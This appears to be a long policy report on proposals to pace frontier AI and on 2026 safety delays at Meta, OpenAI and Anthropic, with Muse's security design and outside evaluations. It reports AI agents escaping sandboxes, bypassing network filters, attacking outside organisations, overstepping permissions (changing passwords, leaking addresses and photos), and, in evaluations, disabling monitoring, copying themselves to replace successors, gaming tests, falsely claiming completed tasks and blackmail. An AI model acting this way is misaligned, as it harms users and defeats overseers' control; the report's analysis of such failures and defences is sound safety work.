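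In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own capabilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Like Zuckerberg, they also argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

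OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's numbers, because the company calculates them on its own internal code.

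OpenAI also did not name a first limit, a verifier or a penalty, or give governments a specific role. These omissions are odd because the company had asked for mandatory rules in September, although it did not withdraw that request. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained about having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. An agreement with no verifier would leave it in much the same position. In the terms of the two-developer example, Amodei wants a law that raises L, while OpenAI is asking both developers to choose delay.

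Neither proposal would do much about the ordinary failures of a personal agent. The waiting period restricts the use of a new model in research, so Meta could put the same model into Muse the next day. Testing could delay an agent by holding up its model, but Amodei's tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. An agent whose model passed them all could still reveal the lowest price a car seller would accept. For such harms, Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, and he says complying with new rules should not protect a company from being sued. He agrees with Zuckerberg that liability is useful, but doesn't think it is enough.

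### Competition law and the interests of the leaders

Competition law is an obstacle to any pact. An agreement among rivals to delay products looks a lot like the conduct that law exists to prevent. Zuckerberg has said that laboratories can act responsibly without a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The *Lawfare* essay argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a joint pause. It recommends that policymakers protect cooperation on safety more clearly.

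A statute would be simpler than an exemption. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, no developer would need an agreement with a rival. But this raises the question of who would write the statute.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everybody. Karpf isn't against regulation and thinks an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he doesn't want Amodei to have the power to set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, is more hostile, arguing that only companies with many lawyers could cope with such rules, so the incumbents would write them and then keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the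 officials who could switch it off. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing.

Whether the rules would favour Anthropic depends on how legislators draft them. A waiting period that covers only frontier models would hurt the leaders most, because companies behind them could use their new models immediately. Audits and paperwork would burden small firms more. Amodei himself does not support leaving the matter entirely to companies such as Anthropic. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

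Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it can be enforced. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they chose to. An outside authority would therefore need both the right to receive these reports and the competence to reject bad ones.

### China, and a developer that refuses

An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day wait for each of two model generations could use up a six-month lead. Freedom Bunker points out that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scores only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence about who could build the next generation first, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Still, nobody knows how long American developers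 could delay without losing it.

In an earlier essay, Amodei had called it untenable to slow the technology substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He now believes that the United States can accept some delay if it also holds China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures make his third step harder, since he is asking for China's cooperation while trying to limit its progress. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have, however, agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

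In the United States, the obvious problem is Meta. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October, and Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls Meta the "weakest link", arguing that a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing member. That overstates the problem a little, because if three of four laboratories take more care, fewer dangerous systems will probably appear, and the three can wait while the fourth is well behind. But Meta now claims to have reached the frontier, which makes it harder for the others to wait. A law would solve this problem, at least within the United States, because it would apply to Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed.

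Supporters of pacing have not obviously slowed their releases either. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November. Google, whose AI chief had backed Amodei, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn of Anthropic told CNBC. That is consistent with what Amodei wrote, and Anthropic has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold. But until somebody quantifies "pacing", outsiders will struggle to tell it from an ordinary release schedule.

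### A pause imposed by governments

Some critics think this is far too little. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to impose a pause. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Amodei says this idea made little sense at the time.

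The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, while he himself thought the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that his figure should have been 85 km/h. The total wait calculated above uses his assumption of six more generations, which he calls optimistic.

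The comparison to driving more slowly toward an edge is fair if slowing AI development teaches researchers nothing new about where the danger begins. Amodei would dispute that, because his case for pacing rests on what researchers can learn from current models. But they could also study those models while development is paused, so his argument doesn't show that the next model has to come soon.

A full stop would be harder to enforce than a slower pace. In the two-developer example, a developer gained 1 by breaking ranks, so any penalty above 1 was enough. If every other laboratory had stopped, a developer that secretly carried on might gain far more, so the penalty would have to be larger. Inspectors would also need to find hidden training runs, including those abroad. For these reasons, supporters of a stop look to governments to enforce it, and sceptics doubt that even governments could.

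Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason no longer applies if a pause includes China, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover, in time to stop, that it was wrong about safety.

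## What the safety delays to Muse and other systems achieved

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in 2026 and gave safety as the reason, although no law or pact required it. Four questions help to judge each delay: whether the developer had stated beforehand its conditions for going ahead, whether it published the results of the extra work, who decided, and what ended the delay.

If only the chief executive knows the criterion for ending a safety delay, it can change when a rival appears. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the extra time fixed anything. The person who decides when to end the delay may also gain from an early release, and can end it for reasons other than safety.

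### The Muse delay by date

Meta's AI leaders decided to build a personal agent after OpenClaw came out in November 2025. Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, ordered 200 Mac Minis so that employees could try OpenClaw. These details, and much of what outsiders know about the delay, come from a New York Times investigation that The Indian Express carried. Infobae's *Mark Zuckerberg ordenó lanzar el asistente de IA de Meta* (2026) and Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?* also credit the Times, so the three articles count as one source on the disputed points.

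Friedman demonstrated Muse to Meta's board of directors in February 2026. Early versions ran on Anthropic's models. In April Meta released Muse Spark, which allowed the agent to run on Meta's own technology. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said that by then the company had a version of Muse it could have released.

Meta held Muse back after employees' tests, in which the agent occasionally disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Shah told Reuters that the company delayed the launch in April because it needed more time to improve security, BOL News reported. In June, Meta recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Muse went on sale on 8 September, four to five months after the April version, which fits Zuckerberg's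 "several months".

Safety work may not have filled all of that time. Over the summer Zuckerberg told employees that agent development had not sped up as he had expected, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Wang later said that Zuckerberg meant the whole industry. But in the week of the launch an employee was still complaining that Muse, when told to watch a website for tickets, stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling anyone. Problems like these gave Meta commercial reasons to keep working on Muse, however secure it was.

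### Two accounts of why it ended

In August the agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was gaining users quickly. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told the Times that Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman to discuss the threat and said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests. In one of them, Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

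A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse for several months "to make sure we got this right". He explained why the delay began, which nobody disputes, but did not address the password.

The two accounts can both be partly true. Meta may have finished most of its planned work by August, and Instinct's launch may have persuaded it not to wait for the rest. In the previous section's payoff example, waiting has the lowest payoff for a developer whose rival has already shipped, and Meta was now in that position. Launching could also have protected some users, because if Instinct's agent was less secure, each month that Meta waited left more people using it.

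A separate report, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), describes an urgent effort by Meta's engineers to close holes in the software that isolates each customer's virtual machine. The work began on 27 August, twelve days before the launch. A program can use such a hole to escape into the host computer, and perhaps into other customers' machines. At least one hole could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta, according to an unnamed Meta source and internal documents that Koebler saw. One was related to a Linux flaw that had become public in July.

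Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post on 18 September that the effort had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". A handful of weeks from 27 August runs past 8 September, so some of the hardening probably continued after customers had begun to use the product. Meta's executives acknowledged the haste in an internal post that described a "mad dash" by several teams. Only the unnamed source claims that haste made the fixes worse. This person felt that Meta wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and spoke of "half-baked protections". Koebler concedes that a security push before a big launch is not unusual. Meta replied that it had refined Muse through intensive internal testing and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and that the work continues, according to Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*.

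Shah told Reuters that the additional work had helped Muse "cross the threshold", meaning the minimum level of safety at which Meta would offer it to users. He did not give a figure for the threshold when he mentioned it at the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse improved enough to meet it or Meta lowered it. If Meta had written down a threshold in April, with a test for it, anyone could compare it with what Muse did in August.

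### What Meta built

After the delay, Meta launched Muse with more protection than an agent that has full access to its owner's laptop. Meta's engineers assumed that someone might already have taken control of the agent, and they tried to limit the damage it could do. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the result as two separate security zones on one computer.

Within each customer's own virtual machine, Muse works in an isolated area that Meta calls the runtime cell, where it opens web pages, reads email and runs programs, including some it has written itself. The cell has its own file system, and a program that gains full control of the cell does not thereby gain full control of the rest of the machine. The more sensitive parts of the system are kept outside the cell. These include the owner's passwords, even those she types into the browser herself, and separate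 models that check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection and other threats.

Sentinel, the last layer, checks outgoing actions against policies set by Meta or the owner, then allows, blocks or refers them. If no policy covers an action, Sentinel asks the owner, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, has said that these requests reach the owner without passing through the model. This is sensible because a hijacked agent could otherwise describe a theft as a routine payment.

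Vellum, a software company, describes a further rule in its breakdown of Muse: once a process has read untrusted content, it can no longer use the network freely and needs a person's approval for external actions. If this is right, it is the strictest part of the design, but Vellum's summary of someone else's product is weak evidence.

Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but that Meta expects the safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that, after the launch, researchers at NebuSec used a malicious web page to break out of the cell and get past Sentinel. They reached only a single user's machine, and Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings.

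### The Rule of Two and the owner's approval

Meta published the standard for judging this design, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025, ten months before the launch. The rule limits an agent to two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input (A), accessing private data or sensitive systems (B) and taking outward action (C). A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty working memory. If a job needs all three abilities at once, Meta wrote, the agent should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find "another reliable means of validation".

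Under the rule, a developer can make an email agent safe in three ways, and the car sale from the first section shows the drawbacks of each. The developer could remove A by letting the agent read messages only from senders the owner trusts, but this would block offers from strangers along with planted instructions. Removing B would mean shutting the agent out of the owner's mailbox and accounts. An attacker could then steal little, but the owner would have to find the service records herself and paste them in. The third way is to restrict C, so that the agent drafts replies but sends nothing to a stranger until the owner has read it. Only this option leaves most of the work to the agent, and it depends entirely on the owner reading the drafts.

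An agent can also switch from one pair of abilities to another partway through a job. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems. This suits research, where all the reading comes first, but not haggling, where the agent must keep reading untrusted messages from a buyer and sending replies.

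A personal agent that does what Meta advertises therefore needs all three abilities for much of its work, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on approval. Meta noted in 2025 that users might confirm warnings without reading them, and that some of the most popular uses, such as background work, would be hard to fit within the rule because asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Muse is largely a product for background work. The company said it would look into using "oversight agents" in place of some human approvals, and Sentinel appears to be the result.

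Muse doesn't ask again about lower-risk tasks that its owner has already authorised, to discourage the reflexive approval that Meta's executives described to Axios. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent proposes 20 outward actions a day, or 7,300 a year, and one in every 1,000 is harmful, which makes about seven harmful actions a year. If the owner has to approve all 20 each day, she soon stops reading and might catch only two in ten of the harmful ones, so about six a year get through.

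Fewer requests make the owner safer only if Sentinel chooses the right ones to send her. Suppose it settles nine-tenths of the actions itself and sends her only two a day, which she reads properly, catching nine out of ten harmful ones. If Sentinel refers 80% of the harmful actions to her, only about two a year get through, and she never saw most of those. But if it refers harmful actions no more often than harmless ones, nearly seven a year get through, which is more than when she approves requests by reflex.

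That makes Sentinel's error rate the most important number about Muse's safety. Under the Rule of Two, an automatic check can replace a person only if it is reliable, and Meta's launch announcement gives no figure for Sentinel's reliability. In late September, Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to the app after an outside researcher found a flaw that could expose personal information, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). A warning helps owners who read it, but it adds slightly to their share of the work, and they can dismiss it without reading it.

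### Failures reported before and after the launch

The reported failures vary a good deal in how well anyone outside Meta can check them.

| Reported failure | When | What the report rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed commands and led employees to fraudulent shops | Testing, before launch | The New York Times, which names no source for it |
| Changed a user's password without permission | Testing, before launch | Two unnamed people who spoke to the Times |
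| Got around its restrictions and exposed a user's iCloud photos | Reported by an employee tester shortly before launch | Internal posts that Reuters reviewed; Meta did not comment on them |
| Gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace | After launch | The Times, which names no source for it |
| Read a user's private text messages and mentioned what it had learned | After launch | The Times, which names no source for it; Meta disputes a similar public claim |

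The photo report is the best supported, because a news agency saw what employees had written at the time. The user had asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The report about text messages is the most contested. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine Inc., claimed on 19 September that Muse was reading his private messages, and that Meta disputes this. The Times may be describing the same case. If so, the report rests on one named witness whose account Meta denies, and an outsider would need the agent's activity log to tell who is right.

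None of the reports describes an attack, although the fraudulent shops come close. In the other cases, the agent seems to have made mistakes while trying to help. The Rule of Two offers little protection against this. When Meta published the rule, it listed agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve.

Sentinel should help with some of them. An address sent to a seller is an outgoing message, so either Sentinel failed to stop it or a permission already covered it, perhaps one that let Muse write to sellers about a purchase. The second explanation would be more worrying, because then nothing malfunctioned. Sentinel monitors what leaves the machine, so it would not catch an agent that reads too many text messages but has not yet sent anything. The protection against that is the owner's choice of what to allow when connecting an app, and Meta (2026) says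 that people decide exactly how much access Muse gets. Aten's complaint is that he had not given it that access.

These cases can't show how often Muse fails, because people report only the failures they notice. The Times counted only "a few safety hiccups", a small number for a system that about 1.8 million people were using every day by early October. Infobae points out that Meta has not said how many security incidents Muse has had in total, or how it changed its internal controls after the launch.

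The cases also don't show how much the delay helped. The April version led employees to fraudulent shops, and nobody has reported that the version on sale does this. Meta may have fixed the fault, or customers may not have recognised the fraud. Meta could measure the difference by running the same tests on both versions and publishing the results.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI's delays mostly affected training. The first was a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. It then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the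 pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Two days before the restart, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. These are better evidence of results than anything Meta has released about Muse. But they explain what went wrong in July, and readers would need a different kind of evidence to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough to justify the restart.

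The delays did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to control which internet addresses it could look up, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a wider pause covering the training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India reported this sequence in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed U.S. government websites.

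The September escape was much less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI responded within days, whereas it had learned of an earlier break-in from the victim's announcement. So the August pause may have improved OpenAI's monitoring more than its containment. OpenAI said it would end the second pause when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This at least ties the end of the pause to safety instead of a date, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is confident.

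Days later OpenAI also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this information to The Wall Street Journal. Of all the delays, this one bears most directly on personal agents, because Muse's testers also saw it exceed its permissions when it changed a password. According to the published accounts, OpenAI withheld a model with this general kind of fault, while Meta released a product in which testers had recently found one. The comparison is imperfect, because neither company has said how often the fault occurred, and a model able to attack other companies' systems can do more harm outside its scope than a shopping assistant can.

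OpenAI kept selling agents in the meantime. It announced Dots, its rival to Muse, about three weeks after Muse's launch and within days of the wider pause. Announcing Dots is consistent with the pause if Dots runs on a model that the pause did not cover. The two decisions also mirror Meta's position in the spring, when Muse Spark was already in public use and Meta was delaying only the agent.

### Anthropic's paused training environments

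Anthropic's delay followed a similar disclosure at the end of July, when it revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. On 31 August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments. These environments are simulated settings, such as a computer network or an office, in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

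This was the narrowest of the pauses, because Anthropic could keep training its models in the safer environments. A narrow pause disrupts less of a developer's work, so the developer will be more willing to repeat it. But it works only if the developer has classified the environments correctly, and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in misconfigured tests.

Halting the evaluations was reasonable, because a test with a faulty boundary endangers strangers, but it also created a safety risk. Until such tests restart, Anthropic learns less about what its models can do to a computer network, and outsiders have less to check. Restarting too early could endanger strangers again, while waiting too long would prolong this gap in knowledge.

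### The delays compared

| What the developer held back | Criterion stated beforehand? | Results published? | Who decided? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Muse, April to September | None known; Shah mentioned a threshold at launch | Design described, no total of incidents | Zuckerberg, according to the Times | Disputed: finished work or a rival |
| OpenAI: training, August | None known for resuming | Yes, on the attack that led to it | OpenAI | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August |
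| OpenAI: training and tool use, September | Only confidence in added safeguards | An account of the trigger | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement was to end it |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | None known; it failed internal tests of scope | No, the press reported the tests | OpenAI | No new date when the news broke |
| Anthropic: higher-risk environments | None known | A post on the measures | Anthropic | It lasted several weeks |

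The first column of answers is the weakest and would be the easiest to improve. Suppose Meta had announced in April that Muse would launch once tests showed fewer than one unauthorised disclosure in 10,000 tasks. A run of 30,000 tasks without a disclosure would support that claim with about 95% confidence. If 2,000 employees each gave the agent five tasks a day, they would finish in three days. The result would be reliable only if employees noticed every disclosure and used Muse much as customers do, and it would be little evidence of how Muse would handle attackers, who adapt to whatever defence they find. Even so, Meta would have had to fix the fault and restart the count after one leaked address, and a rival's success in August would not have changed the result.

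The company that stood to lose from waiting made each decision on the list. In his letter of 10 August, Zuckerberg promised the board a say over release criteria, but the Times describes a meeting of three executives that same month, and the only board involvement it mentions is the demonstration in February. Self-interest doesn't always favour release. OpenAI gave up a flagship product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because a company only pretending to be careful would choose a smaller sacrifice.

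The training pauses are easier to evaluate than the Muse delay. Each pause responded to a particular event that outsiders can investigate, and if a similar event follows, they can see that the remedy was incomplete. This is how we know that OpenAI's August pause did not solve the problem. Meta delayed Muse because of a general worry about security, so almost any later failure is compatible with its claim that the delay was worthwhile.

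## What independent evaluators have been allowed to check

The Muse delay would be easier to judge if someone outside Meta had tested the agent in April and again in September. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta already uses independent evaluators "in several areas", but he named none. Meta's reports on the models behind Muse do name several, and they give enough detail to work out how much each evaluator could see.

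### What makes an evaluation independent

A developer may give an outside firm very little freedom in its testing, so the firm's name in a report is weak evidence by itself that a pledge has been kept. Suppose Meta hires a firm to test whether an agent selling a car will reveal the owner's lowest price. If Meta writes the test messages, the firm can only check whether the agent resists attacks Meta has already thought of. Meta can't train the agent to pass if the firm writes its own messages and keeps them private.

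The firm should test the version that customers will get, and do so early enough that a bad result could still delay the launch. These aims conflict because developers keep changing a product until shortly before launch. The usual compromise is to test early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

It also helps if the firm can switch the safeguards off. Besides seeing what an owner would experience with Sentinel running, it can then see how much the owner's safety depends on Sentinel, and so what an attacker who got past it could do.

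Access to logs and staff matters because an agent can get a good result for the wrong reason. The agent may have kept the price secret only because it failed to open the buyer's message. The firm would see this in a record of the agent's actions or in the reasoning the model writes before answering, and an engineer could say whether the same fault had occurred before.

An evaluation firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings, and even a charity or government body needs the developer's goodwill to get access to an unreleased model. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but investors still find the audits useful, largely because the auditor's opinion is published whether or not it is favourable. Who pays therefore probably matters less than whether the evaluator secured the right, before starting work, to publish without the developer's approval.

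### From a customer's account to a desk in the laboratory

Evaluators' access ranges from what any customer has to something close to what an employee has.

| Access | What the evaluator can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Faults that a customer or an attacker could meet | Failures in other people's accounts, and most causes |
| The public product, with a bounty | The same faults, with a reward for reporting them | The same |
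| A model before release, with its reasoning hidden | Faults that the developer can still fix before launch | Why the model behaved as it did |
| A model before release, with its reasoning visible or safeguards off | What the model might do if the safeguards failed, and whether it recognises the test | How the finished product behaves in customers' hands |
| Internal records after an incident | How a known failure happened | Failures that nobody has noticed |
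| Continuing access inside the laboratory | Whether daily practice matches the developer's promises, even during training | Whatever the developer puts outside the evaluator's permissions |

More access is not better for every purpose, because evaluators who have it often see only a model. The NebuSec researchers who broke out of Muse's runtime cell had less access, but they found flaws in the product that people use.

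Meta also runs a bug bounty for Muse, paying outsiders who report security flaws. The bounty attracts people with skills that Meta may lack and gives them a reason to tell Meta about a flaw instead of selling it. But Meta decides which reports to reward, and bounties generally cover only security flaws, not failures such as an agent accepting a poor price for a car. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports either, because nobody knows how many attempts the hunters made. A month without reports could mean that Muse was secure or that the best hunters were working on other products.

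### The outsiders who tested Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes tests that five outside organisations ran themselves.

| Organisation | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether the model acts covertly or resists oversight | Covert actions at an average rate of 8%, and frequent recognition of the tests |
| Irregular | Hacking, in 27 single tasks and 10 complete attacks | Solved 19 of the single tasks and none of the complete attacks |
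| Scale AI | Resistance to extremely harmful requests | Riskier than GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| HandshakeAI | Attempts by people to talk the model into forbidden answers | 9 of 58 attempts succeeded |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | 6.7% of single attacks succeeded, the most among four models |

Several of these results are unflattering, so Meta did not print only good news.

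Irregular had the most control over its test. It used private challenges, its own agent software and its own methods of getting the best performance out of the model, and it ran each challenge 20 times. Meta then ran the same challenges with a simpler agent and found no significant difference. This is a useful check on both tests, since an error in Irregular's software would probably have made the results differ.

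HandshakeAI had much less freedom. Its testers spent about 149 hours on the work, without seeing the model's reasoning or using automated attacks. They concentrated on sexual, violent and non-violent crime and on self-harm, so their results have little bearing on how an agent treats its owner's mailbox. However, they were able to test the system again after Meta improved it following the first report. They retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and only two still worked. This is a small number of trials, and even if the 34 were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 17%.

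Apollo Research had access to Muse Spark's reasoning as well as its answers. The reasoning often identified Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests, sometimes naming Apollo, and concluded that the model should behave well because of this. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have recorded good behaviour, but Apollo warned that it could not tell how far the results reflected "genuine alignment versus strategic evaluation gaming".

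Meta printed that warning in a footnote. It gave percentages for covert actions, such as the 30% rate at which the model falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks, but none for two more serious findings. When Apollo gave the model a strong goal that conflicted with its developers' plans, the model tried to disable the monitoring at "significant rates" and "often" copied itself to another server to replace its successor. Meta fairly points out that these scenarios were artificial and designed to provoke such behaviour. But without percentages, readers can't tell whether "often" means 30% or 90%.

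Scale AI is the least independent of the five. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In that role, he was one of the two main decision-makers on whether Muse Spark's risks were acceptable. Scale's staff do not work for Meta, and they gave Muse Spark a mediocre score in April, so there is no sign of favouritism. But a good score would persuade few sceptics because of Meta's stake.

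### Tests that outsiders wrote and Meta ran

Outsiders had a different role in the tests for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta found the greatest danger in April. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped write several of the tests of laboratory knowledge. The firm Faculty worked with Meta on 44 tasks about the practical obstacles to making or using such weapons. Meta ran these tasks itself, on isolated computers that only authorised people could use. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers, and agreed that the model could lower the barriers to an attack if it had no safeguards.

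Outsiders helped write the tests and reviewed some of the answers, but Meta ran the tests itself. It had a good reason to do so, because the answers could be dangerous. Meta also withheld the full list of its safeguards, on the grounds that publishing it would weaken them. A government laboratory with the right clearance could check both the answers and the list without publishing either.

Meta's own scientists ran the PropensityBench test on the company's Muse Spark model, so the results are not an outside evaluation. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that researchers at the university and Scale AI led the test's development, with contributors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its 5,874 scenarios give a model simulated access to harmful tools and put it under pressure, for example by limiting its resources, to see whether it uses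 the tools. The university reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to take harmful actions than other leading models.

The academics can vouch for the design of PropensityBench, which a conference accepted after review, but not in the same way for a run they did not conduct. A developer that runs an academic test itself chooses the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, and can withhold a bad result.

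Results can also depend on the choice of test. Meta ran another public test, Agentic Misalignment, in which a model runs a company's email and faces being replaced or having its goal blocked. Muse Spark took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in 47.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly worse than Muse Spark. Both tests are about harm under pressure, yet Muse Spark looks better than its leading rivals on one and far worse than two of them on the other. The scenarios differ, so both results may be correct. The university's account alone would give readers much too good an impression of Muse Spark, and Meta deserves credit for publishing the other result.

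### The model and the agent

None of the April tests covered the agent that Meta now sells. Meta called its section on agents a "forward-looking baseline" because the Meta AI assistant could not yet send an email or book a calendar event for its user. Meta promised additional reports if it used the model in a substantially different setting, which surely includes an agent that has its owner's passwords.

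Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), also predates the agent, since it is dated 9 July, two months before Muse went on sale. It covers a newer model that Meta was about to offer to outside programmers, who could build agents with it. Meta again included the Gray Swan and Scale AI tests, and the results were much better. Gray Swan's single attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, and the model had the lowest risk score of those compared on Scale AI's test.

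The model had also improved at hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 65.4% in April to 92.9% in July. Outside evaluations go out of date about as fast as developers release new models. After ten weeks, the April results overstated the risk from prompt injection and understated the model's hacking ability.

Meta reasonably argues for testing the model instead of each product, because programmers who use the model directly can give it more tools and fewer restrictions than any Meta product does. Meta therefore treats their access as a conservative upper limit on the added risk. If the model alone resists an attack, the same model behind Sentinel should resist it at least as well.

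Meta's own results give some reason to doubt that a model's test results carry over to products built on it. In April Scale AI tested both the bare model and the Meta AI assistant, which adds the product's safeguards. The assistant did worse, with a risk score of 24.0 against the bare model's 20.3. Meta noticed a similar effect in its own tests and explained that the instructions it adds for a product can change the model's behaviour and cancel part of the safeguards' benefit. Muse has different instructions and safeguards from the assistant, as well as a memory of its owner's life, and only testing the whole agent can show whether these make it safer or riskier.

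One of the April tests, which resembled the everyday work of a personal agent, measured whether a model with access to many facts about a user shares only those that a task requires. Over repeated attempts, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the users' personal details in at least one setting where they did not belong. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed slightly more. GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%, but it also left out more of the details that the task needed. Meta ran this test itself and described the risk as one for the future. The July report has no section on this kind of privacy. Muse later reportedly gave a user's address to a Marketplace seller, which is the kind of mistake the test was meant to detect, although the model had changed by then.

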